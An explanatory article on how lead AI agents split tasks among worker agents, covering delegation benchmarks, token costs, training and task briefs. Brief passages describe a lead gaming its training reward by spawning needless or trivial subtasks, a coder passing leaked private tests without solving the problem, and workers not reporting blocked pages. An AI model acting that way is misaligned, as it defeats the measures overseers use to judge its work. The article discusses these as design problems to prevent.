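# How lead AI agents delegate to worker agents and check their work

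## What lead agents and workers are, and how a job passes between them

A multi-agent system is software in which several running copies of language models work on one task. In a common form, one copy splits the job, hands the parts to the others and combines what they return. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both build this arrangement into tools for research and programming. Anthropic has also had one agent manage another in running a small shop. Developers use office terms for these agents, which are programs that pass text to one another. Much of what goes right or wrong depends on which text each program receives.

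A language model takes in text and produces more text. It handles text in *tokens*, which are about as long as a short word and are the units in which developers count and bill model use. A model cannot open a web page or run a program by itself. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model writes a request, such as a web search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, then the model reads the longer text and writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead. The *harness* is the software around the models that starts agents, gives them tools and passes messages between them.

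Everything an agent reads and writes has to fit into its *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. A search agent fills this window quickly. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* points out that every file the agent reads and every tangent it follows stays in the window, which slows responses and raises the cost.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own text in view. Two instances of the same model have the same abilities, but neither has access to what the other has read unless the harness passes a message between them or they share files. The *lead agent* is the instance that splits the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. Developers also call it the orchestrator, main agent or root agent. A *worker*, or subagent, carries out one part. It starts from a *task brief*, the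 instructions the lead writes for it, and sends back a *report* when it stops.

### One query in Anthropic's Research tool

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, gives an unusually full account of one such system, Research, a feature that lets Claude search the web and a user's connected documents. In one test, the system had to find all the board members of the companies in the S&P 500's information technology sector, which requires dozens of independent lookups.

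When a user submits such a query, the harness starts a lead agent. The lead first writes out its reasoning about which tools fit, how complex the question is, how many workers to start and what each should do. It then saves the plan to a memory outside its context window, because the harness cuts off text once the window passes 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost.

Next the lead writes the briefs and starts the workers, usually three to five at a time. Early versions sometimes started 50 workers for a simple query, and a brief as short as "research the semiconductor shortage" led workers to duplicate each other's searches. Each worker runs its own loop of searches in its own context window, often making three or more tool calls at once. After each batch of results, it assesses their quality, looks for gaps and rewrites its next query. When it has enough information, it sends the lead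 a summary of its findings.

The lead combines the workers' findings and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it can start more workers or change its strategy, and the cycle repeats. Once the lead has enough, the harness passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which checks the documents and the draft to find the source for each claim. The user then receives the answer with its citations. The lead writes this answer from the workers' findings, while most of the text they searched stays in their own context windows.

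In the 2025 version, the lead waited for every worker in a batch to finish before it did anything else. This kept coordination simple, but the lead could not correct a worker partway through its task, workers could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could hold up the entire job.

### The two gains claimed for the design

Several workers searching at once finish sooner than one agent making the same searches in turn. Anthropic reported that running workers in parallel, and having each worker make parallel tool calls, cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries.

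The other gain comes from the separate context windows. If five workers each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and return a 2,000-token report, the system has read 750,000 tokens, several times what one 200,000-token window could hold, while the lead has had to read only 10,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had doubted that multi-agent systems were worth their complexity until Anthropic's account appeared, saw getting around the window limit as the main benefit. Anthropic also claimed that separation makes the inquiry less dependent on its early steps. A single agent's early searches stay in its context as it works, whereas a new worker starts with only its brief.

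When a single agent's context window is nearly full, the harness can compress the agent's earlier text so that it can continue without workers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes this for sessions that approach the limit. A single agent with this help is harder for a team to outperform than one that runs out of space.

### The 2025 figures, and what they leave tangled together

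The best-known result from the Research tool is that its multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic did not give the two scores behind it, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. The lead ran on Claude Opus 4 and the workers on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The single agent was Opus 4 alone, so stronger models do not explain the gain.

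It may well have won by using more computation. Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a public benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The number of tokens used, which is roughly how much text the models processed, explained 80% of the variance in performance by itself. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the share to 95%. Anthropic itself concluded that teams of agents do well chiefly because they use enough tokens on a problem.

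In Anthropic's usage data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as chat conversations, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. These figures suggest that multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, but this is a rough guide at best, because people presumably gave the multi-agent systems harder jobs. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems are worth using only when the answer is valuable enough to cover their cost.

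None of this separates the effect of better organisation from the effect of more computation. That would require a test in which a single agent could use as much computation as the team, and Anthropic reported no such run. The two effects are also hard to separate in principle, because a single agent with a 200,000-token window may be unable to make good use of a million tokens unless the job is split among several agents. Anthropic gives roughly this explanation, saying that separate windows add capacity for reasoning in parallel.

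Later work has held the budget fixed. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both designs equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that require chaining several facts together. The single agent matched or beat the teams. Their theoretical argument rests on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If $X$ is the answer, $Y$ the source material and $Z$ a summary made from $Y$ alone, then

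$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A lead that reads only summaries can therefore know no more about the answer than an agent that reads the sources, and will often know less.

Tran and Kiela's argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context window, which real models don't do. By the same argument, teams should become competitive when a single agent uses its context less well or when the team uses more compute. Multi-hop questions are also close to the worst case for delegation because each step depends on the one before it, while the board-member question is close to the best case.

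Other theorists favor teams. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the dispute and cites a proof by Ao and colleagues that the relative advantage of a multi-agent system grows with the depth and width of a task. It also cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into single steps. The paper itself assigns each step a failure probability $\varepsilon(c,b)$, where $c$ is the amount of context the model has to attend to and $b$ is its thinking budget. In these terms, the disagreement is mostly about the size of two effects. Delegation lowers $c$ for each worker, but passing work on has a disadvantage of its own, and which effect is larger will depend on the task and the model.

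### Newer measurements

The models in the 2025 comparison are now several generations old, and single agents have improved a great deal. According to figures R&D World (2026) collected from Anthropic's documents in June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 88.5% in a multi-agent setup. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% in a multi-agent setup.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave a more detailed comparison, in which every agent was an instance of the same model. In one harness, ten equal agents, one designated as lead, all saw the full task and exchanged messages. This team scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. In the other harness, which is much closer to the Research design, a lead started workers that saw only the instructions it wrote for them. This setup scored 2.8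 points above a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens. Both gains are much smaller than 90.2%, but the tests differ, and BrowseComp scores are already close to the maximum. The ten-agent team removed about a third of the best single agent's remaining errors.

Speed changed far more. A team of five was 5.6 times faster than the ten-million-token single agent, and a team of ten was 5.9 times faster, so the second five agents added almost no speed. Anthropic calculated these times from token counts and tool use, leaving out the effects of busy servers. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation, a five-agent team reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent took. The lead-and-workers harness was slower than the team for most of the run but ended with the highest score.

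Costs rose with the number of agents, so the card also doesn't show whether a multi-agent system outperforms a single agent on the same budget. It does suggest that by 2026, the main benefit of using multiple agents on tasks like these was speed, with a modest gain in accuracy.

### How current products arrange leads and workers

Today's products keep the basic pattern of 2025, but the connection between lead and worker is looser. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a worker normally starts with a fresh context window that contains the brief and usually the project's standing instructions, but none of the conversation so far. It returns a summary. According to Anthropic's current documentation, workers run in the background by default while the main conversation continues, and the lead can send a worker new directions partway through or resume one that has finished. Workers can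 start their own workers, down to three layers, with a default limit of 20 running at once.

Claude Code can also create a *fork*, a worker that inherits the lead's whole conversation up to that point. A fork gives up the clean context of a fresh start, but it is useful when a brief would have to repeat too much background.

For much larger jobs, the lead can write a program to manage the agents. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the guide to its hosted agent platform, calls this a dynamic workflow. The program runs many agents in phases, passes results from one to the next and combines them without the lead being directly involved. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, says one run can use up to a thousand copies of Claude. Ordinary delegation on the hosted platform uses one layer of workers, with at most 25 open at a time.

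OpenAI's products work similarly. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a feature in which a root agent can start workers, message them, assign follow-up tasks, wait for them or interrupt them, and then writes the final answer. Three workers run at once by default. The default is six in the newer Agents API, which opened to developers in September 2026 and uses the same harness as OpenAI's programming tool Codex. In the Agents API, the lead and its workers have separate contexts but share one set of files, as on Anthropic's hosted platform, so one agent can change a document that another is using.

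Products differ most in which models they put in the two roles. Some systems use one model for both. Workers in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* feature run on the same model as the request that started them, and a user-defined worker in Claude Code runs on the main conversation's model unless someone chooses another. Other systems mix models, generally to save money, as the Research tool did in 2025. In an example from Anthropic's platform guide, Claude Opus 5.5 leads a code reviewer and a test writer that both run on the smaller Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to Codex from the spring of 2026, pairs a reviewer on GPT-5.4 with a documentation researcher on GPT-5.4-mini, and a later version of the guide recommends the small model for parallel workers that return condensed results.

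Anthropic's platform also lets the cheaper model lead the job. In the company's example, Claude Sonnet 5 does the programming itself and consults Opus 5.5 as an "advisor" before major design decisions.

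## Deciding whether to delegate and how many workers to start

A lead agent first has to decide whether a task needs workers and, if so, how many. The lead in the early Research system started 50 workers for a simple query, an example of *overspawning*, or starting more workers than a task needs. Each extra worker adds the cost of its own searches and gives the lead another report to read.

Anthropic's engineers found that agents struggle to judge how much effort a question needs, so they wrote scaling rules into the lead's prompt. Simple fact-finding gets one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might get 2 to 4 workers making 10 to 15 calls each, or 20 to 60 in total. Complex research might use more than 10 workers with clearly divided responsibilities, with no upper limit. The rules mainly prevent too much effort on simple questions, a common problem in early versions.

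The lead still has to recognise which kind of question it has. In Anthropic's experience, delegation works well when a job splits into many parallel parts, has more material than fits in one context window, or needs many complex tools. It works badly when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's results. In 2025 Anthropic thought most programming offered less parallel work than research.

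### Leads that delegate too little

A lead agent can also delegate too little. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, describes an experiment at the code-editor company Cursor in which hundreds of agents at a time wrote a web browser. In one version, a single lead planned the work, started the workers, reviewed their code and merged it. This lead often did the work itself and would not start more than a few narrow tasks, which Lin attributes to its having too many roles at once. In the final design, the lead did no programming and could only hand out tasks or start further planners that each took over part of the project.

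The wording of the prompt also affected how much work the lead planned. When Cursor's prompt asked the lead to "generate many tasks", it produced only a few, but asking for 20 to 100 tasks led to much more ambitious plans. Anthropic also put numbers in its prompt, though its aim was to restrain the lead. Neither company gives counts from before and after the change, so the evidence is engineers' observations of their own systems.

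### How often leads choose wrongly

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 166 office-style tasks, such as managing course records, analysing stock data and preparing literature surveys. For each task, annotators wrote an ideal plan covering when to start workers, which kinds to use and what each should do. Under these plans, the lead should work alone on 77 tasks and delegate on the other 89.

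One of the 89 tasks is to survey five research papers and deliver the survey as a spreadsheet and a slide presentation. The ideal plan uses nine workers in three waves. Two workers first read the guidance on survey methods and look for candidate papers, then five read one paper each, and finally two write the files. Plans average 8.6 workers for tasks that require only reading and 2.3 for tasks that require only writing. The largest plan uses 34 workers.

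Eight models did the tasks twice, once as a single agent and once as a lead that could start workers. All of them ran in Kimi Code, an open-source programming tool from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and each agent had a 128,000-token context window and at most 100 steps. Let $D_{\text{need}}$ be the tasks that call for workers, $D_{\text{no need}}$ the tasks that don't, and $D_{\text{del}}$ the tasks on which the lead actually started at least one worker (a worker that only plans doesn't count). The two error rates are

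$$\text{under-delegation}=\frac{|D_{\text{need}}\setminus D_{\text{del}}|}{|D_{\text{need}}|},\qquad \text{over-delegation}=\frac{|D_{\text{no need}}\cap D_{\text{del}}|}{|D_{\text{no need}}|}.$$

For example, GPT-5.6-Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, started workers on 154 of the 166 tasks. It delegated on 82 of the 89 tasks that called for workers (92%), an under-delegation rate of about 8%, and on 72 of the 77 that did not, an over-delegation rate of 93.5%. Judged by the annotators' plans, it did not distinguish between the two kinds of task.

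The table gives the same counts for every model. The success column covers all 166 tasks and compares the lead with the same model working alone. The last two columns cover only tasks on which the lead delegated and succeeded, with the single agent's value set to 1. "Critical steps" approximate waiting time by counting only the slowest worker's steps when several workers run at once.

| Lead model | Needless delegation (of 77) | Missed delegation (of 89) | Change in success rate (points) | Critical steps | Cost |
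|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72 | 7 | −21.7 | 1.27 | 2.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 8 | +4.2 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46 | 14 | +10.2 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44 | 15 | 0.0 | 1.08 | 2.02 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39 | 24 | +1.2 | 0.85 | 2.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23 | 35 | −4.2 | 1.14 | 1.93 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 45 | +10.2 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 | 71 | +3.6 | 1.34 | 1.66 |

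The step and cost ratios are calculated from scores that Ding and colleagues publish. Their cost score is $U_c = c_{\text{single}}/(c_{\text{team}}+c_{\text{single}})$, so 50% means equal cost. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 27.4%, so its team cost $(1-0.274)/0.274 \approx 2.65$ times as much as the single agent.

A lead that always delegated would make 77 mistakes on this benchmark, and one that never delegated would make 89. GPT-5.6-Sol made 79 and MiniMax-M3 made 78, so both did slightly worse than always delegating. The other six models made between 58 and 63, but they differed a lot in which kind of mistake they made.

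Changing the setup can shift this balance even with the same model. With three general kinds of worker (a planner, an explorer and a coder), DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated on 49 tasks, missed 47 opportunities and delegated needlessly 7 times. With workers specialised by field, such as one for academic papers and another for market data, it delegated on 118 tasks, missed 15 opportunities and delegated needlessly 44 times. Much of the increase probably came from the prompt for the specialised setup, which instructed the lead to delegate whenever a specialist matched the subtask and to do the work itself otherwise. When the model had to consult the planner first, it missed 14 opportunities and delegated needlessly 47 times.

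Ding and colleagues recommend the specialised setup, which also produced the results in the table. But the lead made more mistakes about whether to delegate when it had specialists (59) than when it didn't (54). The recommendation is based on an index that multiplies how closely the delegated work matches the annotators' plans by the average of the scores for success, steps and cost. A model that delegates less than the plans recommend therefore ranks low even if it scores well on the other three measures. Kimi K3 has the best average on those three and was the only model to beat its single-agent version on all of them, yet it ranks fourth among the eight models.

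### What the extra workers bought

When GPT-5.6-Sol led workers, it failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone, solved only 9 that it had failed alone, and cost $4.20 more per task. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of the 45 failures to a worker's mistake that carried through to the final result. Delegating raised the success rates of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max by the same amount, but it lowered K3's cost by $0.40 per task and raised Qwen's by $1.00.

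In one task, the agents had to collect course enrolment data and produce a spreadsheet, a slide presentation and a Google Sheet. GLM-5.3 had workers read the course data in parallel and then gave each file to a different worker. This took 23 critical steps, compared with 36 when GLM-5.3 worked alone. GPT-5.6-Sol started four workers on the same task but ran them one after another, which took 63 steps, compared with 25 when it worked alone.

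A lead sometimes divides a task well but starts one worker too many. For a literature review on five topics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly gave each topic to its own worker, but then started a sixth to write the document, which the lead could have done itself. The sixth worker took 70 steps and the total came to 97, while a single agent needed only 51 for the whole job.

The changes in success rate are not a fully reliable measure of the effect of delegation. Ding and colleagues compared all 1,328 pairs of runs and found 625 in which the lead's run had some advantage over the single agent's. In 305 of these, the lead had started no workers. They suggest that the delegation prompt sometimes leads the agent to a better solution of its own. Chance probably explains some of these cases too, because most of the models ran at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run. As a lead, MiniMax-M3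 solved 26 tasks that it had failed alone, and it started no workers in 24 of them.

Another test measured the value of good delegation by giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotators' ideal plans along with the tasks. The model followed the plans almost exactly, with 2 missed opportunities to delegate and 1 needless delegation. On the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent, took roughly 13% fewer critical steps, and cost about 3.2 times as much. No other model was tested this way, and a stronger one might benefit more from the plans.

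This result affects how to read the error rates, because the annotators decided which answers were right. They aimed to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory reading out of the lead's context window, without considering price. For a user in no hurry, one agent is probably the better choice for some of the 89 tasks labelled as needing workers, and what counts as under-delegation here may just be a way to save money.

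The survey task, which Ding and colleagues print in full, tells the agent that "this is a multi-agent task" and that a worker must write each file. If tasks in the other group include the same instructions, the over-delegation rates count some delegation that the agent was told to do. The choice of harness could also affect the rates, since Kimi K3 ran in its own developer's tool and GPT-5.6-Sol did not.

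### Splitting a task where its dependencies are few

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, propose a rule that doesn't rely on an annotator's sense of efficiency. They treat an agent's run as a graph in which each step is a point, and an arrow runs from an earlier step to any later step that depends on it. Step $x_t$ depends on step $x_i$ if deleting $x_i$ from the agent's history $\mathcal{H}_t$ would make its next action clearly worse:

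$$Q_t(a_t \mid o_t, \mathcal{H}_t \setminus \{x_i\}) < Q_t(a_t \mid o_t, \mathcal{H}_t) - \delta.$$

Here $Q_t$ is the expected result of taking action $a_t$ after observing $o_t$, and $\delta$ is a threshold that screens out trivial effects.

Some arrows are *bridges*, meaning that removing one splits the graph in two. The rule is to delegate at bridges. In the board-member question, what a worker reads about one company affects the rest of the job only through the list of names it returns, so a single arrow connects that search to the final answer. Fixing a bug is usually different, because the next edit may depend on an error message, a file the agent read earlier and a fix that failed. If any one of these links is removed, the others still connect the edit to the earlier work.

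Splitting a run at a bridge reduces reading because an agent rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose a run has 100 steps and rereading one earlier step counts as one unit. The total is $0+1+\dots+99=4{,}950$ units. If a bridge divides the run into two halves of 50 steps, each half takes 1,225 units, and carrying one result across the bridge adds at most 50, for a total of at most 2,500. Yuan and colleagues prove that a split at a bridge never increases the total amount of rereading, assuming that the whole run is known in advance and that the harness doesn't compress old text.

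In practice, a lead has to guess where the bridges will be. SAIGE, a method from Yuan and colleagues, estimates at each step which later work will depend on the current result. If it finds only one such piece of work and the link to it looks like a bridge, it gives that piece to a worker. The parent agent waits for the worker to finish, so the benefit comes from the shorter context rather than from parallel work.

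They compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three earlier multi-agent methods, all running in OpenAI's Codex with at most four agents. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Earlier multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing a code repository) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
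| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two programming benchmarks, all three earlier methods did worse than a single agent, and SAIGE did about as well as the single agent. Delegation mostly helped on research and everyday tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, the single agent did best on both programming benchmarks and SAIGE did best on the other two.

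Anthropic's 2025 comparison left open whether teams do better only because they use more computation. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE raised the DeepSeek score by 18 points while reading slightly fewer tokens than the single agent (185 million against 189 million) and writing more (about 3 million against 2 million). So at least some of the gain seems to come from how the work was split.

The bridge rule is a plausible explanation of these results, but it has not been well tested. Yuan and colleagues found fewer bridges in the programming runs when they analysed them afterwards, so the rule fits the scores but did not predict them. We also can't conclude much about very large projects from the programming results, because a benchmark task is tiny compared with Cursor's browser, which has many parts that agents can build separately.

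Yuan and colleagues also varied the limit on the number of agents. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE scored 62.5 with a limit of two, 69.3 with three, 71.8 with four, 67.3 with five and 64.0 with six. Raising the limit from four to six nearly doubled the tokens read. These tasks have 2.82 bridges on average, which would divide them into three or four parts, so a peak at four agents roughly fits the rule. When workers could start workers of their own, the score with four agents fell to 66.4 with two layers of workers and 63.2 with three.

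False bridges seemed to do more harm than missed ones, because a worker may wait for information that never arrives. But this finding comes from a measure that divides each score by the tokens used, so it penalises needless workers twice.

### Training a lead to delegate

Prompts and rules work with the habits a model already has. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI tried to train better habits into the lead itself. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

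Training updates only the lead. The workers are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats what they return as outside information, much like a search result. This is because the final answer is a poor guide to how each worker did, since a team can succeed even if one worker fails, or fail even if most do well. If the workers learned from the same score as the lead, training could reward the wrong agent. Training also began with small workers to save computation and moved to larger ones later.

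The lead's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. Early in training, a lead tends to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls "serial collapse", so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for starting workers. If that were the only other term, the lead could collect the reward by starting many workers without dividing the task sensibly. To prevent this, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of assigned subtasks that workers complete.

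A lead could still get around this second safeguard by handing out many trivial subtasks that are easy to finish. To prevent this, the Kimi Team shrinks $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, until only the final result is rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), an outside analysis, also treats this as what stops the lead from gaining reward by starting too many workers. However, it describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for real speedup, while the Kimi Team describes it as a reward for starting workers. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

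The training also limits critical steps, the measure that Ding and colleagues later borrowed:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t}\bigl(L_t+\max_i W_{t,i}\bigr).$$

At each stage $t$, this adds the lead's own steps, $L_t$, to the steps $W_{t,i}$ of the worker $i$ that takes the most steps. If the lead takes one step to start three workers that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31. Splitting the 30-step job evenly between two workers would cut that to 16, while adding a fourth worker with a 5-step job would leave it at 31. A needless worker therefore brings the lead no benefit and no penalty. Once the extra rewards have faded, no published part of the reward penalizes the lead for the tokens its workers use.

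The training tasks also favor delegation. The Kimi Team wrote many of them to be hard for one agent to finish within its limits, for example by requiring searches of many independent sources. The prompts don't tell the lead to work in parallel, but it learns to because working in parallel succeeds on these tasks. The number of parallel workers rose during training.

The finished Kimi system allows up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls per job. On WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, the trained lead with workers scored 79.0%, against 72.7% for K2.5 alone, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, the Kimi Team reports a gain of 17.8 points, from 60.6% to 78.4%, but the single agent in that comparison had no help when its context window filled up. With a harness that discards old text, the same model scored 74.9% alone, so the workers added 3.5 points.

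### More workers, but not always less waiting

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested K2.5 and nine other models as leads on 400 problems of eight types, including downloading sets of files, finding the cause of software failures and writing long surveys. The benchmark shows what happens as the number of workers grows, but it can't test whether a lead delegates when it should, because the lead could not use tools or answer by itself and the harness hid part of the material from it.

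Gao and colleagues measured the average number of workers running at once and the speedup, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. K2.5 ran the most workers at once, as one might expect from its training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and had at least as large a speedup. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup with only a moderate number of workers. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the lead arranges the work, since workers that wait for each other or repeat a job add to the count without saving time.

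Accuracy generally rose with cost on the mathematics and file-download problems, but on five of the other six types of problem, spending more didn't necessarily improve results, and some cheap runs came close to the best. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate lead on six of the eight types, with an average score of 50.5 against 32.8 for K2.5.

Some of these leads did better with written advice. Gao and colleagues had a model extract lessons from earlier runs and added them to the lead's context. The lessons covered how to organise a type of task, small practical tricks, and what each available worker model is good at. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long surveys. The notes on worker models helped most. When four other models received the lessons from GPT-5.4's runs, they improved in 14 of 16 comparisons.

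### The limits that products set

Current tools also cap the number of workers. The limits range from three at once in OpenAI's Multi-agent feature to 25 on Anthropic's hosted platform, though Kimi Code's default is 128. The largest ideal plan in MS-Eval has 34 workers, so it might have to run in batches under any of these limits except Kimi Code's.

Anthropic's hosted platform has a single layer of delegation, the arrangement that scored best in Yuan and colleagues' tests, while Claude Code has three. Cursor's experimental system let planners start further planners repeatedly, but for a project far larger than any of the benchmark tasks.

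Claude Code's cap of 20 workers would have stopped the Research lead from running 50 at once. But it would have done little to reduce GPT-5.6-Sol's needless delegation in MS-Eval, where 77 of the tasks needed no workers.

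## Writing the task brief

An ordinary worker in Claude Code sees none of the lead's conversation, so Anthropic advises developers to have the lead's brief include any file paths, error messages and decisions the worker will need. For example, a lead might find that the obvious fix for a bug breaks the login page. If it then writes only "fix the bug" in the brief, the worker may well try the same fix again.

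Some leads can also attach files. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns a branch of mathematical physics into proofs a computer can check. Its lead can give a worker a style guide, a list of statements known to be false (with counterexamples), or a memo from an earlier worker that searched the library of existing proofs. The memo lets a worker writing a new proof reuse those results without repeating the search. The lead also chooses which files the worker should edit and which it should only read.

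### From one vague request to three briefs

When the early Research lead told its workers only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one explored the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. All three workers had followed the brief as written, so they could not tell that they were dividing the job badly.

Anthropic then taught its leads to state four things in every brief: an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries for the task. To see how this works, imagine that a user who works for a carmaker asks whether the chip shortage could happen again. The lead could write three briefs, each of which starts by explaining who the user is and what they want to know:

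| | Worker 1: the past shortage | Worker 2: supply today | Worker 3: future supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021. | Find out which chips used in cars are hard to buy now. | Find out how much new capacity for car chips will open in the next three years. |
| Output format | Up to five causes in order of importance, each with a source. | A table of chip types and delivery times, with the date of each figure. | A list of factories with opening dates and any delays. |
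| Tools and sources | Company reports and trade statistics from 2020 to 2022. | Distributors' published delivery times and the carmaker's own purchasing records. | Chipmakers' announcements and government subsidy records. |
| Boundaries | Stop at the end of 2022. Make no forecasts. | Use figures from the past six months. Leave out the 2021 shortage. | Include only factories under construction. Leave out current supply. |

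The objective specifies which shortage each worker should study. The output format makes the results usable. Without it, Worker 2 might return an essay with undated delivery times, and the lead couldn't tell which figures were current.

The line on tools and sources matters most for Worker 2, because the carmaker's purchasing records aren't on the web. Anthropic gives a similar example, an agent searching the web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages. Anthropic's early agents also chose pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic PDFs, until engineers added advice on source quality to the prompts.

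The boundaries keep Workers 1 and 2 from duplicating each other's work. They can also set a stopping point, which Anthropic's early agents often needed because some searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, includes a brief for finding out why a schedule is out of date. The brief forbids the worker to edit files and ends the search after one testable cause or 12 minutes.

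My three briefs don't overlap, but no worker covers 2023 and 2024. Each brief looks fine by itself, so the lead would have to compare all three to notice the gap.

Making a brief longer doesn't necessarily make it clearer. UT Austin's example of a bad brief ends with "Be thorough", which gives the worker no question, source or stopping point. In the improved version, the worker must return at most five claims about the measured costs of agent teams, each with a link and the supporting passage, and stop after three sources. Neither Anthropic nor UT Austin gives figures for how much the four fields help.

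### How well models divide up information

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write briefs when they already have all the information they need. Each of the 110 scenarios lists two to six roles, such as coder and reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The model must write each role a prompt containing only what that role needs. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on how to format prompts, which may help the model write the briefs but is useless to the workers. In another version of the test, the model only lists which pieces go to which role. A response passes if every role gets exactly the pieces in the answer key.

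Across both versions, 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, followed by models including GPT-5.6 Sol (35.7%) and Claude Fable 5 (31.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, a strong programming model, passed only 13.9% of the time.

These rates understate how good the briefs were. With five roles and 12 pieces of information, a model has to make 60 decisions about what to include. If it gets each one right 98% of the time, it passes only $0.98^{60} \approx 30\%$ of such scenarios. When Opus 4.8 wrote full prompts, it included 94% of the required pieces, and 93% of the pieces it included belonged there. The scoring program also looks for distinctive phrases from each piece, so it can fail a good paraphrase.

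Still, some of the mistakes could do real damage. Models often left out background that several roles needed, like the sentence about the carmaker in my example. They omitted it for 12% to 39% of the workers that needed it to do the job and 17% to 45% of the reviewers, depending on how the scenario arranged the roles. They also mixed up which worker owned which file, for instance by sending instructions about the solution file to the agent writing the plan. Occasionally a model put the instruction to read a file inside that same file, where the worker would find it too late.

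Too much information in a brief can also do harm. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coder who should see only the public tests, while a reviewer holds a private set. If the lead copies the private tests into the coder's brief, the coder can write a program that passes them without solving the real problem.

Sun and colleagues scored the briefs without running the workers, so we don't know how often these mistakes would have spoiled the result. One of the simple remedies they tried was asking three weaker models to first note what each role needed and why, but this did not raise the models' pass rates.

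### When the lead adds a wrong detail

A lead can also fill in details that the user never gave. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that could search the web with a lead that had to send each question to a worker. In one test, the user listed several titles and asked for the release year of each, without saying that they were books. One was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, acting as lead, told its worker to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of that name. The worker answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the book.

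GPT-5 was relying on what it had learned in training. When it told a worker what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for books from 2014 to 2019 but only 6% of the time for books from 2026, which came out after its training data ended. As a single agent, it also guessed in its searches, and was right 63% of the time for the 2026 books. A single agent can compare its guess with the search results and revise it, whereas a worker receives the guess as part of its instructions. In another case, GPT-5 asked a worker for the year of a film called *The Calamity Club*. The worker came across the 2026 novel of that name three times but still guessed 1913, and the lead accepted this.

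On the 2026 books, GPT-5 got 91% right by itself and 60% when it had to delegate. Across all four models and four topics, which included economic growth rates and Nobel laureates' ages, single agents and leads both averaged 77% on older facts. On recent facts, single agents averaged 75% and leads 66%. Workers also hit blocked web pages and didn't always report them, so wrong briefs don't explain all of this gap.

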